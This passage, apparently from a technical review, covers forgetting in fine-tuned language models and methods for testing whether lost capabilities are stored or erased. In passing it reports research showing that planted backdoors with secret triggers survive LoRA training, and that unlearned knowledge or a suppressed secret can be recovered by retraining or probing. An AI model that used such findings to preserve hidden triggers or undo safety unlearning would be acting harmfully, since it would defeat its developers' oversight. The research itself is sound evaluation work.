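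It is still unclear which part of the network loses the old task. Wang (2025), in *Real-Time Detection and Quantitative Analysis of Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning*, attributes the loss to changes in the output layer rather than in lower layers.

### How new facts can hide old ones

Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic*, explain how training on new facts can hide old facts and later reveal them. They pretrained a small Transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on two groups of 2,000 invented people. For each attribute, group A's answers came from one half of the possible answers and group B's from the other half. They then used ordinary fine-tuning, without adapters, to train the model on 500 new people whose answers all came from group B's half.

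Recall of group A collapsed, then partly recovered as training continued, although group A never appeared in the training data again. It then declined slowly. When the new answers came from both halves, recall declined slowly without the collapse and recovery.

Palit and colleagues reproduced this pattern in a two-layer network that is simple enough to analyse. Each fact has a key, which stands for the question, and a value, which is the answer. The key of fact *i* is

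*k*ᵢ = √α μ + √(1 − α) *e*ᵢ

The vector μ is the same for every fact, *e*ᵢ is specific to fact *i*, and α sets how much the keys have in common. Real prompts also share a part, since "The hometown of … is" stays the same for every person. The network multiplies the key by a matrix to get a hidden state, rescales it to a fixed length, and uses a second matrix to turn it into a score for each answer. Every layer of a Transformer also does this rescaling, which is called normalization.

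Training on *n* new facts moves the hidden state *h*ₐ of an old fact at the rate

d*h*ₐ/d*t* = −(1/*n*) Σ (*k*_b · *k*ₐ) δ_b ≈ −α × (average of δ_b)

The sum runs over the new facts *b*, and δ_b is the direction in which moving *b*'s hidden state would increase its error fastest. The specific parts of the keys are nearly perpendicular, so all the overlaps *k*_b · *k*ₐ are close to α. Early in training, every new fact needs the same correction, which is to make answers from group B's half more probable. The average of δ_b is therefore large, and all the old hidden states move in the same direction. This raises the scores of the new answers for every old question, so they outscore group A's answers.

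Normalization makes this worse at first. Suppose the fact-specific part of a hidden state has length 1, and the shared shift has grown to length 3 at a right angle to it. The total length is √10, or about 3.16, so after rescaling, the fact-specific part has 32% of the strength it would have had alone.

Normalization later reverses the shift. Let *s* be the length of the shift, σ the length of the specific part of a new fact's hidden state, and *d* the number of entries in the hidden state. To a first approximation,

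d*s*/d*t* = α√*d* × σ(σγ_shared − *s*γ_specific) / (*s*² + σ²)^(3/2)

Each γ measures how strongly one part of the hidden state favours the correct new answer over what the model currently predicts. The shared direction only indicates which half the answer is in, so γ_shared soon falls to about zero. After that, the sign of γ_specific determines whether the shift grows or shrinks. While the specific parts still favour wrong answers, γ_specific is negative and the shift grows. Once the model has learned the new facts, γ_specific is positive and the shift shrinks for both old and new facts. Without normalization, the γ_specific term disappears and the model never recovers the old facts.

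Slow erosion has a different cause. The specific parts of two keys overlap slightly, so learning each new fact also shifts each old hidden state in a slightly different way. These changes build up, and nothing in the training reverses them.

The made-up scores below are for one old fact, whose correct answer is Boston. Denver is another of the old answers, and Osaka and Lagos are in the half of the answers used for the new facts.

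| Stage | Boston | Denver | Osaka | Lagos | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | Boston |
| Shared shift adds 5 to the new half | 4 | 1 | 6 | 5 | Osaka |
| Shift shrinks to 1 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 1 | Boston |
| Changes specific to this fact build up | 3 | 1 | 2 | 5 | Lagos |

In the second row, subtracting 5 from both new answers puts Boston ahead again. In the last row, subtracting the remaining shift of 1 still leaves Lagos ahead, because most of Lagos's rise is specific to this question.

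### Removing the shift from trained models

The small Transformer behaved much as this account predicts. At the lowest point, it gave the right answer for only 12% of group A's facts, but the right answer still ranked first within its own half for 86% of the group's facts. Palit and colleagues then subtracted from each answer's score its average change across group A's facts about the same attribute. This removed the collapse and left only the slow decline. In a version with feed-forward blocks, the same subtraction raised recall at the lowest point from 53% to 99%.

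The timing also fits. Across five combinations of learning rate and batch size, the lowest point came anywhere from step 34 to step 100, but in every case the model had learned between 36% and 44% of the new facts by then. The collapse was deeper with a higher learning rate and shallower with 125 new people instead of 500. Zheng and colleagues likewise found little spurious forgetting when the new task covered only 20 or 200 people.

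Palit and colleagues also tested OLMo 2 1B, a pretrained language model with about a billion weights. The old facts were 422 real facts, and the model recalled 87% of them. The new facts were about either invented people with random attributes or real products and their manufacturers. No new answer began with the same token as an old answer.

The old questions have many different wordings, so this model has no single set of hidden states to average over, and the researchers edited the weights instead. For each matrix in the Transformer blocks, they used singular value decomposition to find the strongest component of the change made by fine-tuning, then subtracted that component from the matrix. It typically accounted for about 15% of the change's squared size. As a control, they subtracted a random component of the same size. The table gives recall in percent.

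| New facts | Step | Old facts: as trained | Old facts: strongest removed | Old facts: random removed | New facts: as trained | New facts: strongest removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented people | 80 | 28 | 77 | 28 | 3 | 1 |
| Invented people | 400 | 38 | 70 | 38 | 90 | 40 |
| Real products | 80 | 73 | 88 | 73 | 46 | 25 |
| Real products | 400 | 55 | 79 | 55 | 100 | 66 |

Removing one component restored most of the lost facts, while removing a random one had no effect. With real products, recall of the old facts never recovered during training. Palit and colleagues attribute this to the product names, which hint at the manufacturer. On their account, the shared direction therefore stays useful for the new facts, so training does not remove it. They acknowledge that the two sets of new facts also differ in other ways.

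The edit also lowered recall of the new facts, so it might only have returned the model to an earlier stage of training. Palit and colleagues checked this by comparing the edited and unedited models when both recalled the same share of new facts. With real products, when that share was 34%, the edited model recalled 88% of the old facts and the unedited one 73%. Going back to an earlier checkpoint would therefore not have given the same result.

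The random control is weaker because a random component isn't part of what fine-tuning changed. A stricter control would shrink the whole update by about 8%, which also removes 15% of its squared size. If that restored fewer old facts, it would confirm that the strongest direction matters, not just the update's size.

It is less clear that this mechanism explains Zheng and colleagues' results. In their data, the answers about old and new people came from the same pools. Palit and colleagues found only a slow decline in that situation, but Zheng and colleagues saw a collapse within 150 steps. Their model had learned the question format in a separate stage, and what it learned there may have been easy to disrupt, so models may lose access to their facts in more than one way.

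### Twenty facts written with LoRA

In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) looked for hidden facts after LoRA training. They taught Qwen3-4B twenty invented facts one at a time, including that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. For each fact, they trained a new rank-16 adapter on all the attention and feed-forward matrices, then merged it into the weights before starting the next fact.

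One version of the training repeated the same statement in two formats. The other used 24 varied examples, including rewordings, questions and consequences. After the twentieth fact, the model correctly answered 1% of questions about the first nineteen with repeated statements and 46% with varied examples. The figures were 3% and 37% for a second set of invented facts.

How the later facts were trained mattered much more than how the earlier one was. In a separate experiment, O'Neill and colleagues wrote one fact, followed by ten others:

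| Training of the first fact | Ten later facts: repeated statements | Ten later facts: varied examples |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated statements | 9.0% | 47.8% |
| Varied examples | 7.8% | 44.2% |

The percentages are accuracy on the first fact after all the writes. One possible reason for the difference is that 24 steps on a single sentence change the weights more than 24 steps on varied examples. The researchers did not control for this.

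To look for traces of the forgotten facts, they measured the log-probability of a plain statement of each fact. Over three runs with repeated statements, the model failed every question about a fact in 54 cases. In these cases, the statement kept a median of 69% of the log-probability it had gained when the fact was written. For example, if writing a fact had raised the statement's log-probability by 20, about 14 of that gain would remain, and the statement would still be over a million times as probable as in the original model.

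The wrong answers also suggest an access problem. In 69% of them, the model gave content from a fact it had learned later. This pattern resembles the shared shift toward new answers, but O'Neill and colleagues did not test for that mechanism.

The researchers acknowledge that the log-probability evidence is indirect. Training on a series of short invented statements might make all such statements more probable, including ones the model never learned. Comparing the probability of each true statement with that of a false version, such as one in which Zorvathine melts when heated, would show whether the model still stores the fact.

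After twenty writes with varied examples, accuracy on 100 unrelated test items also fell, from 81.0% to 62.3%. But the model could still use information it was given. With the relevant fact back in the prompt, it answered 77% of the questions that required applying the fact or combining it with other knowledge.

### A trace is not a usable skill

Removing the shift and relearning both restore correct answers, so they show that the model still stored what it needed to produce them. A probe or a raised log-probability shows only that some related information remains. A model might assign a higher probability to the sentence about Zorvathine and still be unable to generate a correct answer about how to melt it.

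A hidden capability is still a loss for anyone using the model. In OLMo trained on real products, more training never brought the old facts back, and the edit that restored them removed a third of the new ones. When a capability is hidden, a falling score is misleading about what the model stores, but it may accurately measure what users get.

Most of the evidence concerns isolated facts. Zheng and colleagues could rule out relearning because the facts in one half of the data could not be inferred from those in the other half. Arithmetic can't be split this way, since practising some additions teaches a model how to do others. If a fine-tuned model recovers its arithmetic after a little practice, it may have regained access to the skill or relearned it.

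Reasoning can also fail when the model hasn't lost any of the skills it needs. If a model gets each step of a ten-step problem right 99% of the time, it solves about 90% of such problems. If the rate drops to 95% per step, it solves about 60%. The model can still do every step, but less reliably, so there is no single hidden answer to uncover.

Zheng and colleagues' tests on released models include reasoning, but they don't settle the question. After Llama-3-8B-Instruct was trained on mathematics, apparently with full fine-tuning, its score on the BBH reasoning puzzles fell from 52.9% to 9.1%. Its score on the yes-or-no questions of BoolQ fell to 8.8%, far below the 50% expected from guessing, so the training probably did much of its damage to the form of the answers. With a quarter of the learning rate, the model scored 42.9% on BBH and 78.7% on BoolQ. The lower rate did less harm, but these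 scores don't show whether the model trained at the higher rate still stored its reasoning ability.

Even factual knowledge erodes gradually as training continues. In Palit and colleagues' small Transformer without feed-forward blocks, removing the strongest component after 1,200 steps raised recall only from 29% to 37%. In the two-layer network, blocking the shared shift throughout training prevented the collapse, but after 5,000 steps the network recalled 45% of the old facts, compared with 51% without the block. Similarly, rehearsing 16 of the 128 old facts raised the lowest recall of the others from 17% to 50%, but raised their final recall only from 54% to 62%.

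### Would the same happen with low-rank updates?

Only O'Neill and colleagues trained adapters. They also compared merging the adapters with keeping them all separate and active, though the separate versions had adapters on fewer matrices. Accuracy on questions that required using the earlier facts was 46% with merging and 44% without. It was 47% with an added penalty that made the adapters respond to more nearly perpendicular inputs, so reducing the overlap hardly helped.

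The shared shift should also occur with LoRA. In the two-layer network, a rank-1 update (one column times one row) is enough to produce it, so even the lowest-rank LoRA can. In the small Transformer, the attention matrices that write content into the activations accounted for 84% of the shift, and LoRA often adapts those matrices. Developers also tend to use higher learning rates with LoRA, and higher rates made the collapse deeper.

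The effect of low rank on erosion is harder to predict. A rank-16 update responds to only 16 input directions, which limits how many separate changes it can make, but all facts must share those directions. Two random vectors with 4,096 entries typically have a cosine similarity of about 1/√4,096, or 0.016. LoRA's first matrix starts at random values and compresses each vector to 16 numbers, which raises the typical similarity to about 1/√16, or 0.25. At least early in training, new facts could therefore disturb individual old ones more than they would under full fine-tuning.

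Experiments with LoRA only partly answer this question. *Why LoRA Fails to Forget* (2026) reports that models often keep a backdoor, a planted response to a secret trigger, after LoRA training on another task, while full fine-tuning is more likely to overwrite it. The paper argues that low rank alone does not explain the difference. Because these backdoors still respond to their triggers, the result shows that old associations can survive LoRA, but it does not show that LoRA makes them inaccessible while leaving them in the model.

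The weakening of intruder dimensions described earlier is the closest match to Palit and colleagues' edit. But the test of that method measured how well the models predicted ordinary text, so it doesn't show whether they recovered any particular lost answer.

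## Which tests can reach a capability that ordinary prompts do not show?

An evaluator who suspects that a model still has a capability it no longer shows can change the prompt, the scoring, the sampling, the adapter or the weights. A recovered answer is more direct evidence about the model people use when the test changes less. More intrusive tests can reveal capabilities that the others miss, but they can also create the capability being tested for.

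### Rewriting the prompt

The mildest test keeps the model as it is, with its adapter on, and rewrites the request without giving away the answer.

One test puts a few worked examples before the question to show the model the kind of task and the form of the answer. But the examples can also teach a simple skill during the test, so the evaluator should give the same examples to a model that never had the skill.

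If prompting fails to recover a capability, that is weak evidence that the capability was erased. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) describes how researchers trained Yi-6B to unlearn some material, which cut its score on that material from 78.90 to about zero. The model scored 0.01 with five worked examples in the prompt and 0.03 with adversarial prompts, but retraining brought the score back to 78.21.

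Format repair supplies the missing answer format instead of examples. *Fine Until Fine-Tuned* (Sheikh, 2026) used it on Qwen3.5-9B-Base, training only rank-32 LoRA adapters throughout. Sheikh trained a "drilled" model on 579 of the base model's own solutions to mathematics problems, about eight times each, and a "once-trained" model on 4,480 solutions, once each. Both then solved about 95% of 221 held-out competition problems. Sheikh next trained each model for 20 updates of ordinary instruction tuning at three times the earlier learning rate.

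These models reason in a marked block before they answer. After the instruction tuning, neither opened the block on its own, and each solved at most about a third of the problems. When Sheikh opened the block for them, the once-trained model solved 94.7% and the drilled model 59.3%. The once-trained model had therefore lost only the tendency to start reasoning on its own. Opening the block widened the gap between the two models from 9.7 to 35.4 points.

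The drilled model often stopped partway through its reasoning. Sheikh added the word "Wait" whenever a reply stopped early or lacked a final answer, up to eight times, and used the once-trained model as a control by treating it the same way. This recovered 41% of the drilled model's extra loss. When the later training stage instead taught the models to give bare answers, the same method recovered only 6.5%. Under Sheikh's preregistered criterion, the 6.5% result counted as a real loss of competence, but a later retraining test overturned that reading.

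#### Making the question look unfamiliar

Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan (2024), in *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference*, proposed a less obvious change. On their account, a model implicitly infers which task a prompt poses, and fine-tuning biases that inference toward the tasks it trained on. Their method, conjugate prompting, makes a question look less like the fine-tuning data while still requiring the same capability. Because most fine-tuning data is in English, translation often does this:

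1. Translate the question into another language.
2. Let the fine-tuned model answer it in that language.
3. Translate the answer back and score it by the usual rule.

The method recovered some abilities that instruction tuning and code training had suppressed. The demonstrations used small transformers and released models such as ChatGPT, so they are not direct evidence about adapters.

The starting model should answer the translated questions too. In an invented example, it scores 80% in English and 65% in French, while the fine-tuned model scores 40% and 62%. The fine-tuned model is only 3 points behind in French, so most of its 40-point deficit in English comes from failing to use a capability it still has. A poor French score would be harder to interpret, because fine-tuning can damage other languages more than English, as the CapTrack results showed.

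### Ranking answers by probability

An evaluator can also rank the candidate answers by probability instead of parsing the model's reply. An unusual format or a length limit then cannot make a capability look lost when it isn't. This method would be a natural check on the Llama model that scored 12% on two-option questions after LoRA training.

Suppose a model trained to label texts by topic now answers "What is the capital of Australia?" with "geography". Its probabilities, again invented, are 0.95 for "geography", 0.02 for Canberra, 0.004 for Sydney and 0.001 for Perth. The written answer is wrong, but the model gives Canberra five times the probability of Sydney, the next most probable city.

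Ranking the right answer first shows that the model can still distinguish it from the alternatives, but not that it could produce the answer unaided, since recognizing a correct proof is easier than writing one. The wrong options must be of the same kind and similar length, or the model can succeed by rejecting those that look out of place. The original model must be scored the same way, and scoring the options without the question helps correct for phrases that are likely in any context. If the ranking is no better than chance, parsing was not the only problem, but another prompt might still reveal the capability.

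In *HyperRepair*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a LoRA adapter on Qwen2.5-7B to classify requests to a voice assistant, then ran 15 general benchmarks with the adapter on. Twelve score how the model ranks candidate answers, and three require it to write a solution. The results show how far these two kinds of scoring can diverge.

| Benchmarks | Scoring | Starting model | With the adapter |
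|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 12 | Ranking candidates | 65.8% | 57.6% |
| MATH | Written answer | 39.3% | 0.0% |
| HumanEval | Written code | 56.1% | 1.8% |
| MBPP (short programs) | Written code | 63.8% | 0.0% |

On the twelve benchmarks scored by ranking candidate answers, no score fell by more than 17 points. An adapter trained on short labels may only have stopped the model from writing long answers. But the benchmarks that require written answers also test different skills, and the ability to write a program may be easier to damage than the ability to choose an answer. A test that distinguishes these explanations would score the same questions both by ranking answers and by having the model write them. In mathematics, the ranking version could compare a correct worked solution with a copy containing one wrong step.

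### Sampling more than once

A capability can also survive as an answer the model gives only occasionally. Pass@*k* is the share of problems that at least one of *k* sampled answers solves. If a model solves a problem with probability *q* on each try, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − *q*)^*k*

With *q* = 2%, a single sample will almost always fail, but 64 samples succeed 73% of the time. In practice, evaluators draw *n* samples, count the *c* correct ones and compute

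pass@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

which is the chance that a random choice of *k* of those samples includes a correct one. With 2 correct samples out of 64, pass@8 is about 24%.

A success shows that the fine-tuned model can still reach the answer, but users benefit only if something, such as a program that runs the tests, picks out the correct sample. A run with no successes gives only an upper limit on *q*, the chance that a single sample succeeds. If *q* were 5%, 64 samples would all fail about 4% of the time.

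Guessing is the main thing to control for when using pass@*k*. On a four-option question, eight random guesses include the right answer 90% of the time (1 − 0.75⁸), so pass@*k* is almost useless for measuring capability on multiple-choice tests. It works better when answers are hard to guess. Answers in the AIME mathematics competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 64 uniform random guesses would include the right one about 6% of the time.

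Pass@*k* can also reveal a loss that single answers do not show. Huang and colleagues extended their reinforcement-learning runs on mathematics from 200 to 500 steps. The table gives average percentages over three sets of competition-style problems.

| Method | Pass@1, step 200 | Pass@1, step 500 | Pass@64, step 200 | Pass@64, step 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 47.6 | 48.9 | 78.6 | 73.6 |
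| LoRA, rank 8 | 46.9 | 49.2 | 76.7 | 73.8 |
| Orthogonal, block 32 | 47.9 | 47.8 | 77.2 | 75.8 |

Pass@1 held steady or rose while pass@64 fell for every method. That can happen if training makes frequent solutions more frequent and removes rare ones. For example, if training raises a model's success rate from 60% to 90% on one problem but lowers it from 3% to 0% on another, average pass@1 rises from 31.5% to 45%, while average pass@64 falls from about 93% to 50%.

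The measured drops depend on very few problems. Two of the three sets are small, with 30 and 40 problems, and each set counts equally in the average. For full fine-tuning, the whole drop comes from five problems in those two sets. The result is a good reason to measure pass@*k* after long reinforcement learning, but with one training run per method, it isn't enough to rank the methods.

#### Sampling from earlier checkpoints

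During training, a model can start answering a question correctly and later get it wrong. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Sampling for Forgotten Reasoning in LLMs*, saved eight checkpoints while training Qwen2.5 models on mathematics, apparently with full fine-tuning. They counted the questions that at least one checkpoint answered correctly but the final one answered wrongly, and called this temporal forgetting. The models always chose the most probable token, so random sampling did not cause the changes.

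| Qwen2.5-7B run | Benchmark | Right at the end | Right at some checkpoint | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | MATH-500 | 73.8% | 89.6% | 15.8 |
| Reinforcement learning | OlympiadBench | 39.7% | 58.7% | 19.0 |
| Supervised | GPQA | 25.3% | 81.4% | 56.1 |

Across all the models and these three benchmarks, the difference ranged from 6.4 to 56.1 points. These figures are shares of all questions by the paper's own definition, although the abstract describes them as shares of the final errors.

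The highest figures come from GPQA, where guessing could produce them because each question has only four options. A model that guessed at random at each of eight checkpoints would answer 90% of the questions correctly at least once, but only 25% correctly at the last checkpoint. The other 65% would look forgotten, even though every answer was a guess. The MATH-500 and OlympiadBench results are better evidence because guessing rarely produces a correct written mathematical answer.

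Li and colleagues spread their samples over all eight checkpoints to recover solutions that had vanished during training. With 64 samples per problem, this raised the share of 2024 AIME problems solved by over 19 percentage points compared with sampling from the final checkpoint alone. They also extended the method to LoRA, where each extra checkpoint requires storing only one more adapter.

However, an earlier checkpoint's success shows only that the model could solve the problem at that point in training, not that the final model still can. A test of the final model has to take all its samples from that model.

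### Turning the adapter off or down

If lost answers come back when the evaluator switches the adapter off, the adapter caused the loss and the test software is working. But with the adapter off, the evaluator is testing the starting model. The recovered answers show what the developer had before training and can return to, but not what the adapted network still stores.

*ReCALL* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) adapted the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B to image search with rank-16 LoRA, then tested it on 1,000 searches that the starting model had solved by answering questions about the images. The adapted model ranked the right image first 62.3% of the time on one dataset and 55.8% on another. Some of the gap comes from the selection, since only searches the starting model got right were included, along with any it got right by luck. The two models also worked differently, as the adapted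 one compared vectors instead of reasoning in words. The paper improved the adapted model by training it further on corrected examples, so the improvement isn't evidence that the model still had the ability before that training.

Scaling the adapter gives a range of models between the two:

*W*(*c*) = *W*₀ + *c* × Δ*W*

Here Δ*W* is the adapter's update, *c* = 0 gives the starting model, and *c* = 1 gives the fine-tuned one. Recovery at an intermediate value of *c* is no better evidence of storage than recovery at zero, as the two-by-two network from the first section shows. With *b* = (−1, 1), the input (1, 0) produces the scores (1 − *c*, *c*). At *c* = 1 this network has lost the information, but at *c* = 0.4 the scores are (0.6, 0.4), which gives the right answer again. The network with *b* = (0, 1.5), which kept the information, recovers in the same way. Scaling the update therefore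 can't distinguish an erased capability from an inaccessible one.

Scaling can show whether the gain required the loss. The evaluator measures performance on the target task and retention at several values of *c* and plots one against the other. Huang and colleagues did this for a Qwen2.5-7B model that they had trained on mathematics with orthogonal fine-tuning. They scaled the angle of the trained rotations, because mixing the old and new weights directly would no longer give a rotation.

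| Strength of the rotation | Mathematics | General score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (starting model) | 35.3 | 47.0 |
| 0.1 | 43.1 | 48.2 |
| 0.3 | 45.8 | 48.6 |
| 0.5 | 46.6 | 46.9 |
| 0.7 | 47.4 | 45.3 |
| 0.9 | 45.0 | 44.3 |
| 1 (fine-tuned model) | 46.9 | 44.4 |

At a strength of 0.5, the model kept nearly all of its gain in mathematics and lost almost nothing in general capability. This strength corresponds to about 71% of the trained angle, because the scale applies to the square of the angle. The mathematics score dipped at 0.9, so differences of a point or two may be noise.

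Scaling also raised pass@64 after the long reinforcement-learning runs, from 73.8% to 75.3% for LoRA and from 75.8% to 78.5% for orthogonal fine-tuning. The scaled scores use the best of the tested strengths, chosen on the same small problem sets, so part of the improvement may be luck. A developer should choose the strength on one set of questions and report the result on another.

### Repairing the weights

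A weight repair changes the fine-tuned network selectively in the hope of removing the damage and keeping the new skill. Abro and Tahir (2026), in *Spectral Unforgetting*, repaired models after full fine-tuning. They treat each matrix's update as a few strong components that carry the new task, plus a mass of weak ones left by noise in training. The repair has four steps:

1. Subtract the starting matrix from the fine-tuned one.
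2. Split the difference into components with singular value decomposition.
3. Delete every component weaker than a threshold, which for a square matrix is 2.858 times the median singular value.
4. Add what remains back to the starting matrix.

They trained Qwen3.5-4B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on seven tasks each and tested every model on nine other benchmarks. In 13 of the 14 cases, the score on at least one benchmark fell by 3 points or more, which the paper counts as damage. The paper calls these falls collapses, but 19 of the 30 were under 10 points. In the worst case, medical training cut Qwen's score on grade-school word problems from 93.0% to 1.1%. The repair reversed 87.6% of that fall, which implies a score of about 82%.

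On average, the repair reversed 81% of the damage and kept 73% of the incidental gains on other benchmarks. Averaging the old and new weights reversed 76% and kept 56%. Averaging is a useful control because any step back toward the starting weights tends to restore old abilities. The two methods reversed similar amounts of damage, which suggests that much of the recovery came from moving back, and that the repair's selective deletion mainly helped to preserve gains.

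The result also seems to conflict with the edit by Palit and colleagues, who restored facts by deleting the strongest component. Both edits move the weights toward the starting model, so their success doesn't show which components cause the harm.

This repair can't fix a LoRA update. A rank-16 update to a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has at most 16 nonzero singular values out of 4,096, so the median, and therefore the threshold, is zero. The method would keep every component and leave the model unchanged. Abro and Tahir include rank-16 LoRA only as an alternative way to train. It avoided 86% of the damage that full fine-tuning had caused but reproduced only 5% of the incidental gains. The damaged cases are by definition the ones where full fine-tuning did badly, so comparing methods on them favours any alternative.

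#### Adding a repair network

Tang and colleagues attached a small network to the LoRA models without changing their weights. The network reads the fine-tuned model's activations and adds a correction just before the final step that turns activations into token scores. A gate sets the size of the correction based on the prompt, so the correction should not affect requests from the target task.

The researchers first trained a separate repair for each of nine LoRA models, using labelled general questions. They then trained another network to generate such repairs from a "fingerprint", the average shift in a model's activations on 150 general prompts. Without further training, this network generated repairs for models adapted to three tasks it had not seen. Across two base models, the repaired models reached 93.4% of the starting models' average general score and kept 99.5% of their performance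 on the target tasks.

For the voice-assistant model, the repair raised the MATH score from 0.0% to 35.8%, close to the starting model's 39.3%, and the HumanEval score from 1.8% to 36.0%. An extra network with 9.6 million parameters probably didn't contain that much mathematics, so most of the skill must still have been available in the adapted model.

But other results show that the repairs did more than restore lost performance. On one multiple-choice benchmark, a repaired Qwen model scored 70.4%, while the starting model scored 51.4%. Because the starting model never reached the higher score, the repaired model must have gained the extra 19 points from the labelled training questions, by learning either knowledge or just a better way to answer. Replacing the tailored repairs with one shared repair lowered the average general score by only 2.24 points, so most of the benefit was not specific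 to what each model had lost. Attaching the same repair to the starting model would show how much of the improvement is new.

### Reading the activations

A probe of a model's activations can succeed even when the model's own answers are no better than chance, as in the random-label experiments by Zhang and colleagues. In such cases, the activations still contain information related to the capability.

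However, the probe itself can learn the answers. A linear probe on 4,096 activations per example can fit any labels for 1,000 examples, even random ones, as long as no example's activations are a weighted sum of the others'. Its accuracy on its training examples therefore doesn't show that the model has the capability, and the evaluator needs to test the probe on held-out questions.

A probe can answer held-out questions by memorizing labels if those questions mention the same items as the training questions. To detect this, the evaluator gives each item a shuffled label, trains the same type of probe on those labels, and tests it on new sentences about the same items. The model can't contain an arbitrary assignment made after its training, so any accuracy above chance comes from the probe memorizing the labels. If a probe scores 90% with true labels and 85% with shuffled ones, very little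 of the 90% is evidence about the model.

The prompt may hold enough information for the probe to predict the answer without the model having the skill, as when a film review contains the word "dreadful". Training the same probe on a comparison model, either one that never had the skill or one with random weights, measures how much the probe can do alone.

In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) avoided these problems with a measurement that needs no trained classifier. They pretrained small transformers on an invented grammar in which several sequences can express the same symbol, like synonyms. Then they fine-tuned all the weights on text that used only half of the synonyms. The models quickly stopped writing the other half.

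To test whether the models still understood the deleted synonyms, Luo and colleagues swapped a kept synonym for a deleted one in the input and compared the resulting activations. As a baseline, they swapped in a different symbol instead of a synonym. The activations for the two synonyms stayed almost identical long after the models had stopped writing the deleted ones, and drifted apart only after orders of magnitude more training. The models also still made nearly optimal predictions when the deleted synonyms appeared earlier in a sequence, so they were using the information, which a probe alone can't establish.

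The time until the models stopped writing the synonyms was inversely proportional to the learning rate, and the time until the activations drifted was inversely proportional to its square. Halving the learning rate would therefore double the time until the synonyms disappeared and quadruple the time until the activations drifted.

A failed probe doesn't establish erasure either. The information may sit in another layer, or in a form that a linear classifier can't read.

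### Retraining briefly

The most intrusive test is to train the model a little further and measure how quickly the capability returns. Sheikh did this with the drilled models that prompting had failed to restore, training them on correct solutions to new mathematics problems. After instruction tuning, a single update of 32 examples raised accuracy from 59.3% to 84.7%. Five updates closed 98% of the gap to the once-trained model, whose accuracy barely changed under the same training. Another drilled model recovered almost as fully from near-zero accuracy.

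Those problems could still have taught some mathematics, so Sheikh also trained the models on answers to everyday chat prompts. These answers showed the form of reasoning but contained almost no mathematics. Twenty updates closed 98% of the gap after instruction tuning and 97% after the bare-answer stage. This is strong evidence that the later training had suppressed the skill, contrary to the conclusion from the "Wait" test.

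With LoRA, a capability may also recover quickly because the original weights are still in the sum, so further training can restore it by cancelling part of the adapter. This would work even for the two-by-two network whose outputs had become identical. Quick recovery therefore does not always show that the adapted network still had the capability before retraining.

#### Separating recovery from teaching

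Testing for a general skill requires both held-out questions, which Zheng and colleagues used for isolated facts, and a comparison model that never had the skill. It is hard to find a model that never learned ordinary arithmetic, but a developer can invent a skill and use a model that was never taught it.

Suppose a developer invents a system of units with its own conversion rules. They teach it to model A but not to model B, then fine-tune both on the same legal documents with LoRA. Finally, they retrain both on the same conversions and test them on new ones. All the numbers below are invented.

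| Updates of retraining | Model A: learned the rules, then lost them | Model B: never learned them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 10% |
| 5 | 71% | 18% |
| 20 | 88% | 55% |
| 100 | 93% | 92% |

After 100 updates, model A has recovered completely, but model B has reached the same level from nothing, so A's recovery is not evidence that it had kept the skill. After five updates, A has gained 59 points and B only 8. Learning during retraining can account for roughly 8 of A's points, and the other 51 suggest that A had kept something. Evaluators should therefore retrain for only a few updates and measure often as they do.

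Even then, A might learn faster for a more general reason, such as having practised with the same names and question format. *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning* (2026) controls for this by comparing links between items and answers that a model had learned and lost with links it had never learned, after matched exposure. The model relearned the lost links faster in all three runs, by an average of 0.177 on a log-probability scale. For a third group of items, the model had earlier learned a wrong answer of the right type. If practice with the questions alone sped up learning, the model should also have learned this group faster than the never-learned one, but the difference was only −0.002.

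#### When retraining fails

A capability that doesn't return may need different training. The evidence here comes from deliberate unlearning, where researchers try to remove something on purpose.

*SAEs Can Improve Unlearning* (2025) concludes that recovering removed knowledge through retraining depends strongly on the learning rate. Retraining at a rate of 0.000001 hardly changed the models' scores on removed biology knowledge.

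The format of the retraining data can matter more than its subject. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reports that retraining on the same people or things in a different format did not bring removed answers back. Retraining on different people or things in the original format did bring them back, even though the data did not contain the removed answers.

The tests can also give conflicting results. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) edited a model to suppress a planted secret, but a probe could still read the secret perfectly. Training on the secret itself restored it within one to three steps, while 50 steps on related text without the secret left its probability below 0.3%. A network with random weights also stayed below 2% on that text. Taken alone, the related-text test would suggest that the edit had erased the secret, and training on the secret can't rule that out because it supplied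 the secret to the model.

### What each result supports

The table assumes that the starting model passes the ordinary version of the test.

| Test | If the capability appears | If it doesn't | Main control |
|---|---|---|---|
| New prompt or format | The running model still has it | Another prompt might work | Same prompt on the starting model and on one without the skill |
| Ranking by probability | The model can tell right answers from wrong ones | Parsing was not the only problem | Matched wrong options, and scores without the question |
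| Pass@*k* | The model can still produce it, perhaps rarely | Its success rate is low, though perhaps not zero | The rate expected from guessing |
| Adapter off | The starting model has it, and the adapter caused the loss | The test or the loaded weights may be faulty | Same questions and scoring with the adapter on |
| Adapter scaled down | A better balance of target and retention exists | Lower strengths don't help on this test | Strength chosen on separate questions |
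| Weight repair | The capability is recoverable with the starting weights | This edit removed the wrong part | An equally large step back toward the starting weights |
| Added repair network | The model has it, or the repair taught it | The repair may be too small or badly trained | The same repair on the starting model |
| Probe | Related information is in the activations | It may be in another layer or form | Held-out questions, shuffled labels and a model without the skill |
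| Brief retraining | The capability is cheap to restore | Other data or another learning rate might work | Held-out questions and a model that never had the skill |

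## How should a retention test be designed and read?

Recovery tests are used to explain a loss, so a developer needs them only after an ordinary retention test has found one. Before looking at the fine-tuned model's scores, the developer should decide what the model must keep doing and how large a loss would matter, and should measure how much the scores vary when nothing has changed.

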